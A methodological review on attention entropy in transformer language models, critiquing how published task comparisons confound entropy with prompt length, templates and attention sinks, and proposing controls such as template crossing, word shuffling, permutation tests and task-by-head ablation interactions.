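### Vectors that already hold other tokens

All these measures treat a token's vector as if it represented only that token. This is true in the first layer, but in later layers the vector also contains information that earlier attention layers copied from elsewhere in the text.

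Brunner and colleagues estimated this mixing in BERT by using gradients to measure how strongly each input token affects each later vector. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total influence on its vector after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, some other token influenced the vector more than the original token did in 30% of cases.

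A simple linear map could still identify 93% of the original tokens from their final vectors. A token can therefore be identifiable from its vector even when most of the vector's content comes from context.

Decoder models show a similar trend. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) split each hidden state in GPT-2 Medium into the part that came from the token itself and the part that the network had added. The token's part kept a constant length of about 3.1, while the added part grew from 6.3 in an early layer to 9.7 in a late one.

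Mixing between tokens in earlier layers can make a head appear to draw on fewer words than it does. Suppose a full stop collects information evenly from ten words in one layer, and in a later layer a head at the last token puts all its weight on that full stop. The later head has an entropy of zero, although it receives information from all ten words. If a model gathers information early on one task and late on another, the entropy of its layers will differ between the tasks even if both answers depend on the same number of words.

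Jain and Wallace suspected the same difficulty in recurrent networks, and contribution weights don't remove it. These weights measure what a vector adds to one layer's output, not which of the original words supplied the information in that vector.

### What the weights still show

If a token's weight is exactly zero, as when a causal mask or a sliding window hides it, the head can't read that token's vector, though it may receive the same information through another token. A very small weight is less conclusive when there is a strong sink. If the sink has 95% of the weight and a very short vector, a token with 3% may supply most of the output.

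For ordinary tokens, a larger weight usually means a larger contribution. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the most attended tokens also form a more coherent group than random ones, with weighted vectors that lie closer to their sum. However, many tokens outside the group had similar vectors, so they could have supplied the information too.

Attention weights are therefore most useful for finding tokens that might matter. If a head gives more weight to the numbers in a mathematics problem than to the surrounding words, a researcher can set the value vectors of those numbers to zero in that head and check whether the answer changes. Repeating the test on other tokens whose attention-weighted value vectors are equally long would show whether the numbers matter in particular or any disturbance of that size would change the answer.

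## How well do published comparisons of tasks rule out these causes?

Published comparisons rule out few of these causes for attention entropy, although some include careful checks on other measurements. Three recent studies show the range of comparisons. Fartale and colleagues compare recall with reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks that mainly need knowledge with tasks that mainly need reasoning. (This is a different team from the Wang, Ji and colleagues who plotted entropy against position.) *Convergence Without Understanding* relates entropy to problem difficulty.

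| Comparison | Prompts | Models | Entropy calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and reasoning | 30 of each | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Each head's weights at the last prompt token |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Questions from 24 benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Weights at the last prompt token, averaged over the heads in a layer |
| Easy and hard problems | 200 per model | Six models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters | Each head's weights, with the entropies averaged over heads and layers |

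None of the three published comparisons removes attention sinks or reports how much attention they receive, so a difference in total entropy in any of them may not reflect a difference in the entropy of attention over the other tokens.

### Recall and reasoning

Fartale and colleagues had a language model list countries with their capitals and continents, then turned the list into questions using fixed templates. A recall question asks for one fact, as in "What is the capital of France?" A reasoning question gives two facts, for example that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and asks which continent Paris is in.

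For each of the model's 784 heads, the researchers calculated five statistics of the attention weights: the entropy, the largest weight, and measures of focus, spread and inequality. They called a head specialised if at least three of the five differed between the tasks, with a corrected p-value below 0.0001 and an effect size of at least 1, meaning that the two tasks' averages were at least one within-task standard deviation apart. By this rule, 583 heads (74%) were specialised. Of these, 239 favoured recall, 219 favoured reasoning and 125 were mixed. The researchers take this as strong evidence that heads have different roles in the two tasks.

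The design is meant to hold linguistic complexity constant. It does hold subject matter constant, but the printed examples differ in length. The recall question has 6 words and the reasoning question has 17, or about 7 and 19 tokens with punctuation. The maximum entropy at the last token is therefore 1.95 nats for the recall question and 2.94 for the reasoning question. The paper doesn't report prompt lengths. If the experiment wrapped each question in a 30-token chat template, the gap between the maximums would shrink from 1 nat to 0.28, but length would still identify the task.

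Its abstract and introduction also describe puzzles modelled on the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out a rule from examples. Because such a puzzle has to include its examples, it would usually be much longer than a question about a single fact. The dataset section describes only the geography questions, so it is unclear whether the puzzles contributed to the results.

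The effect sizes among the specialised heads range from 2.8 to 13.8 and average 6.83. Fixed templates can easily produce values this large because they make the prompts within each task almost identical. Suppose half the recall prompts have 7 tokens and half have 8, while half the reasoning prompts have 19 and half have 21. A head that always spreads its attention evenly would have an average entropy of 2.01 nats on recall and 2.99 on reasoning, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 within each task, so its effect size would be more than 16.

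A strict p-value threshold doesn't help either, because it guards against chance differences, and a difference between two templates isn't due to chance. With 30 prompts per task, any statistic that completely separates the two groups has a p-value of about 3 in 100 billion. The three statistics also aren't independent findings, since all five statistics come from the same weights. For example, spreading attention evenly over more tokens both raises the entropy and lowers the largest weight.

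The reasoning prompt also contains its answer, "Europe", while the recall prompt doesn't contain "Paris". A head that copies words from the prompt can therefore copy the answer only in the reasoning task. That would be a real difference in processing, but between copying and remembering, and the model could answer the reasoning question from memory anyway. Asking "What continent is Paris in?" without the two facts would be a useful control, because the answer stays the same.

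Both questions in the printed pair end in a question mark, so attention entropy at the last token is computed from query vectors for the same token. This rules out a difference in the final token as a confound for that pair.

The ablations provide evidence that doesn't depend on entropy. According to the abstract, disabling the recall circuits lowered recall accuracy by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling the reasoning circuits lowered reasoning accuracy by a comparable margin. If this pattern holds, it is much better evidence for separate components than the entropies are. Prompt length can change a head's entropy without changing what the head contributes, but it less easily explains why removing different sets of heads harms different tasks. The templates might still explain this, because heads that carry "Europe" from the premise to the answer would matter only for the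 reasoning prompts.

The ablation results also need stronger support. One version of the paper calls the ablations inconclusive in its conclusion and mentions technical constraints on removing heads in its limitations section. If the accuracies come from the 30 recall questions, a fall of 15 percentage points means four or five fewer correct answers. In that version, the abstract also mentions Llama models, but the experiments described use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

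### Knowledge and reasoning

Wang and colleagues sorted 24 benchmarks into 8 that mainly test knowledge, such as questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and 16 that mainly test reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. They sorted the benchmarks by design, before looking at the model's internals, and they acknowledge that some test both. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, counts as reasoning although it also requires a lot of knowledge.

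The researchers gave the model each question without any template or instruction and measured attention entropy and activation sparsity at the last token. Activation sparsity is the share of entries in the hidden state between −0.01 and 0.01.

One published comparison averaged the attention weights over a layer's 28 heads before computing Shannon entropy, so its entropy values also reflect how much the weights differ between heads, which can add as much as 3.33 nats.

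The entropy results are limited. In the lower layers, entropy showed a less clear pattern across benchmarks than sparsity did. This comparison favours sparsity because the researchers had ordered the benchmarks by their sparsity profiles. They don't report a test of whether entropy differs between the knowledge and reasoning groups.

They examined sparsity much more closely, asking whether features of the input could explain the differences in the first four layers.

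| Check on lower-layer activation sparsity | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with average prompt length | 0.43 |
| Correlation with the share of tokens containing digits or mathematical symbols | −0.09 |
| Agreement with the original order of benchmarks after adjusting for length | 0.92 |
| Agreement with the original order after giving every prompt the same ending | 0.37 |
| Difference between knowledge and reasoning, original prompts | p = 0.19 |
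| Difference between knowledge and reasoning, same ending | p = 0.21 |

To adjust for length, they estimated how sparsity changes with the log of prompt length within each benchmark, then predicted every benchmark's sparsity at one common length. This hardly changed the ranking of benchmarks by sparsity. To give every prompt the same ending, they added a new line with "Answer:", which reshuffled the ranking and brought the benchmarks closer together. They conclude that the lower-layer differences depend on how the input ends and decline to draw conclusions about knowledge and reasoning from lower-layer sparsity alone.

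With 8 benchmarks in one group and 16 in the other, only a fairly large difference would be statistically significant, so the p-values don't show that the two groups are the same.

These checks all concern sparsity, so their results may not carry over to attention entropy. Sparsity is a proportion, so its maximum is the same at every length, whereas the maximum entropy at the last token is log n, which grows with length. An adjustment for length that barely changes the sparsity results could therefore change the entropy results a good deal. The effect of the ending seems more likely to carry over, because the attention weights are computed using a query derived from the last token's vector. Testing this would only require rerunning the same prompts and calculating attention entropy.

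In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues also controlled for the prompt template. They trained probes to read the correct option from the last token's hidden state, using two knowledge benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. The template for knowledge questions asked only for one letter, while the template for reasoning questions also asked the model to put its thinking and its answer inside tags. Because the template changed whenever the type of task did, they ran all four benchmarks under both templates in three models.

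Averaged over the models, the probes were still more accurate on the knowledge benchmarks under either template, so the templates don't fully explain that contrast. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though, much of the contrast comes from SciQ. The best probe beat the majority-class baseline by 0.69 on SciQ's science questions, but by only 0.22 on BioMixQA's biomedical questions, close to the 0.18 on LogiQA's logic questions.

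In the same runs, the longer template increased the share of the last token's attention on instructions and response cues, while the share on the question and answer options hardly changed. Since the shares sum to one, the extra attention must have come mostly from tokens outside the question and options, possibly including sinks. Such a shift can change total entropy even if the model attends to the question as before. The researchers recorded attention shares but didn't calculate entropy under the two templates, so the size of the effect on entropy is unknown.

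Attention entropy gave a clearer result in a comparison of right and wrong answers. On SciQ, LogiQA and the mathematics benchmark MathQA, entropy fluctuated more during responses that ended in a wrong answer, at both layer 3 and layer 22. Comparing responses within a benchmark removes differences between benchmarks, but not differences in response length. The researchers sampled 101 evenly spaced positions from every response, which lines up short and long responses, but the number of visible tokens still grows more over a longer response. After a 100-token prompt, the maximum possible entropy rises by 0.69 nats over a 100-token response and by 1.61 nats over a 400-token one. If wrong responses tend to be longer, their entropy could vary more for this reason alone.

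Wang and colleagues describe all their results as associations and note that they did no ablation or other causal test. The associations are better supported for the probes than for attention entropy.

### Easy and hard problems

*Convergence Without Understanding* gave 14 models 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). It measured a problem's difficulty by how many models solved it. The models' hidden states were more alike on hard problems (0.897) than on easy ones (0.830), on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1.

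The study proposes attention entropy as the mechanism. On this account, hard problems make attention more diffuse, so each head averages over many tokens and loses what is specific to its model. In six models, entropy tended to be higher on harder problems. The correlation between a problem's entropy and the number of models that solved it was between −0.41 and −0.48, which accounts for about 17% to 23% of the variance.

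These correlations come from 200 problems per model, but the study doesn't report how many came from each benchmark. If the problems came from several benchmarks, differences between them could produce the whole correlation. Suppose half the problems come from a benchmark where an average of 9 of the 14 models answer each problem correctly, and half from one where an average of 5 do, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each benchmark. Suppose also that entropy averages 0.4 nats higher on the harder benchmark, perhaps because its prompts are longer, with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats within each. Even if entropy is unrelated to the number of models that answer correctly within each benchmark, the correlation between the two over all the problems is −0.44.

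Length could also matter within a benchmark, since mathematics problems with more steps often take more words to state. Agreement among the six models doesn't rule out either explanation if they were all given the same problems, as with Moghadasi and Ghaderi's twelve categories.

To check robustness, the study repeats the similarity analysis with three prompt formats, smaller samples, other similarity measures and models without instruction tuning. None of these checks covers entropy. Calculating the entropy correlation separately for each benchmark, adjusted for token count, would show how much of the correlation remains.

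GSM8K would be the most informative case because the similarity pattern reverses there, with models more alike on easy mathematics problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). The study suggests that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must compute in similar ways, though it notes that this explanation needs independent validation. If diffuse attention makes models alike, either hard mathematics problems produce more concentrated attention than easy ones, or some other cause outweighs entropy in mathematics. An entropy correlation for GSM8K alone would help decide between these possibilities.

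The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also incomplete. Difficulty is associated with both entropy and similarity, but the study doesn't test whether entropy predicts similarity among problems of equal difficulty. The entropy figure is an average over all layers, even though the similarity gap is absent in early layers and peaks near the end of the network. The limitations section describes the entropy analysis as correlational, yet the conclusion presents entropy as a concrete explanation.

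### Entropy as a source of hypotheses

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* uses entropy more modestly. It covers three small models trained on puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The main results, from more than 1,000 runs, are about accuracy. For instance, a decoder solved 24.3% of large-grid puzzles after training on small grids and 65% after training on large grids.

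The entropy analysis used one small-grid puzzle and one large-grid puzzle, both of which all three models solved after large-grid training and failed after small-grid training. Each puzzle is the same in both training conditions, so prompt length can't explain a difference between the conditions, but the models' parameters can.

In the decoder, the two entropy curves were nearly indistinguishable, even though one version solved the puzzles and the other failed. In a model with a separate encoder and decoder, entropy fell to about 1 nat in the last layers after large-grid training, but stayed between 4.6 and 6.3 nats through much of the network after small-grid training. Behaviour can therefore change greatly with or without a large change in entropy.

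One study measured attention entropy and also hid one part of the prompt (the system message, the worked examples or the test grid) from attention in five neighbouring layers at a time, recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The encoder–decoder model had diffuse attention but clearly depended on the worked examples. Its entropy alone could not have shown this dependence.

In the third model, hiding the system message made the probability of the correct answer drop sharply around layers 5 to 9. The system message normally opens the prompt, so hiding it probably hides the first token as well. Some of the apparent dependence on the instructions may actually be dependence on the attention sink.

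The researchers used two puzzles and one model of each type. They present the results as a source of questions for larger studies and explicitly not as evidence of a mechanism, which is as much as the entropy data can support.

### Crossing tasks with templates

Wang and colleagues' template swap is easy to extend to attention entropy. Researchers write every task in every template and compare the entropy across the combinations. The values here are hypothetical.

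| Entropy (nats) | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 | 1.8 |

A study that used the short template for recall questions and the long one for reasoning questions would report a difference of 0.6 nats. The full table shows that 0.5 of this comes from the template and 0.1 from the task. If the task difference were 0.1 in one template and 0.6 in the other, the report would need to give both figures.

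Some tasks change when their template changes. Putting the facts about Paris and France before the recall question would give away the answer, so the question would no longer test recall. Irrelevant facts avoid this problem. "If Cairo is the capital of Egypt and Egypt is in Africa, what is the capital of France?" has 18 words, one more than the printed reasoning question, and the model still has to recall the answer.

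### Scrambling the text

Shuffling the words of a prompt keeps its vocabulary and roughly its length but destroys most of its meaning. If two tasks still differ in entropy after shuffling, the difference doesn't require the model to understand either task.

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, studied a different entropy. They converted the hidden state after each layer into next-token probabilities and calculated the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how uncertain the prediction is at that depth. They gave six models short stories with one of three tasks: continue the story, count its words, or identify its main idea or subject. The instruction came before or after the story, each task had two phrasings, and some stories had their words in random order.

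A simple classifier then identified the task from the entropies of the generated tokens, scoring between 94.8% and 98.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 2,400 prompts included the scrambled stories, but the study gives no separate score for them, so the classifier may have done worse on them. A stricter test would train the classifier on intact stories and one phrasing, then test it on scrambled stories and the other phrasing.

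The form of the answer could also explain the differences, since a word count looks quite different from the continuation of a story. In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues asked two models for poems, scientific pieces and chat logs, and the classifier recognised the format with scores of 97.8% and 98.7%. Output format alone can therefore separate these profiles about as well as task type did.

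For attention entropy, shuffling should leave full stops and newlines where they were, because a delimiter that moves towards the start can absorb attention from more queries. The template and the last token should also stay fixed. Researchers also need to decide whether to scramble the instruction. Ali and colleagues scrambled only the story, which leaves word counting intact as a task but makes it much harder to continue the story sensibly. Scrambling the instruction as well removes the task altogether.

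A difference that disappears after shuffling is harder to interpret, because shuffling destroys both the task and ordinary grammar, and the difference may have depended on either.

### A classifier that sees only the surface

Before interpreting entropy, researchers can check how well a classifier identifies the task from surface features alone, such as the last token and the number of tokens, full stops, newlines and digits. If even a flexible classifier does no better than guessing, those features are distributed similarly in both tasks and are unlikely to explain a difference in entropy.

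At the other extreme, the features may identify the task perfectly, as they would with the geography questions if the other prompts resemble the printed pair. Statistical adjustment can't fix such a comparison, and new prompts are needed. In the geography example, no recall prompt would be as long as a reasoning prompt, so a regression would have to extrapolate to estimate the entropy of a long recall prompt.

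In cases between these extremes, researchers can test whether entropy helps identify the task when surface features are already used. Suppose surface features identify the task in 80% of new prompts. If adding entropy raises accuracy to 81%, entropy carries little information about the task beyond those features. If accuracy rises to 92%, entropy reflects something the chosen features miss. That could still be vocabulary, so a second baseline should use the words themselves, as Nabi's did.

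### Counting prompts, not heads

A model with 784 heads produces 23,520 entropies from 30 prompts. These are not independent observations, because all the heads process the same 30 prompts.

Suppose the entropy averaged over heads is 0.1 nats higher on one task than on the other, and that this average varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 30 prompts per task, the standard error of the difference is 0.077 nats, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. If a researcher instead treats every entropy from every head as a separate observation, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.007 nats and the same gap appears to be nearly 14 standard errors.

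Fartale and colleagues avoid this mistake within each test, since they compare one head across prompts. But a reader would repeat it by counting the 583 specialised heads as 583 independent confirmations, because one unusual feature of the prompts can affect hundreds of heads together. A permutation test accounts for this dependence between heads. Researchers shuffle the task labels among the prompts, keeping each prompt's heads together, and count how many heads pass the rule after each shuffle. They then compare the real count with those counts.

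A permutation test shows whether the two sets of prompts differ, but not why they differ or whether the result extends beyond the templates used. Thirty questions from one template provide evidence only about that template. Cross-validation has the same limit. Fartale and colleagues found that 18 of 28 layers kept their label in at least four of five subsets of the data, but every subset used the same templates.

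To support a claim about recall and reasoning in general, a study has to vary the wording of each task and count each wording as one observation. With three wordings per task, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three, so a two-sided permutation test can't produce a p-value below 0.1. Four wordings per task lower the minimum to 0.03. Wang and colleagues likewise count each benchmark as one observation when they compare 8 benchmarks with 16, which is one reason their p-values are larger.

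### Ablation with a task-by-head interaction

Ablating heads on one task shows that they matter, but not that they matter more for that task than for others. Zeroing a single head in *Convergence Without Understanding* changed up to 63% of a model's answers to 30 problems it had solved. The paper rightly treats this as a sign of general importance, since removing a head can disrupt all later computation.

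To provide evidence that two tasks use separate components, a study must remove each set of heads and measure accuracy on both tasks. The table shows the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, for two hypothetical outcomes.

| Heads removed | Outcome A: recall | Outcome A: reasoning | Outcome B: recall | Outcome B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall heads | 15 | 0 | 15 | 12 |
| Reasoning heads | 0 | 14 | 10 | 14 |

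Each set of heads lowers accuracy on its own task by the same amount in both outcomes. The interaction distinguishes them:

interaction = (recall loss − reasoning loss, without recall heads) − (recall loss − reasoning loss, without reasoning heads)

The difference is 15 − (−14) = 29 points in outcome A and 3 − (−4) = 7 points in outcome B. In outcome B, both sets of heads matter to both tasks, and only a small part of the damage is selective.

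Small samples make the interaction uncertain. With 30 questions per task, a rough 95% interval around the 29 points in outcome A runs from 11 to 47, even if the two zeros are exact. The interval around the 7 points in outcome B would include zero.

Accuracy can also mislead if the model starts with more confidence on one task than on another. If its recall answers are much more probable than the alternatives and its reasoning answers only slightly more probable, the same disruption would change more reasoning answers. Measuring the fall in the log probability of the correct answer reduces this problem. Removing random heads from the same layers, with output vectors of similar length, shows how much damage to expect from any removal of that size.

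Researchers should also choose the heads on one set of prompts and remove them on another, ideally with a different template. If removing heads chosen on short recall questions also harms recall in long prompts, and harms reasoning much less in both kinds of prompt, the template is a poor explanation for the difference. To connect this result to attention entropy, researchers can check whether the heads whose entropy differs most between the tasks are also the heads whose removal affects the two tasks most differently. If they aren't, the ablations may still support the claim that the tasks rely on separate components, but the entropy difference did not identify those components.
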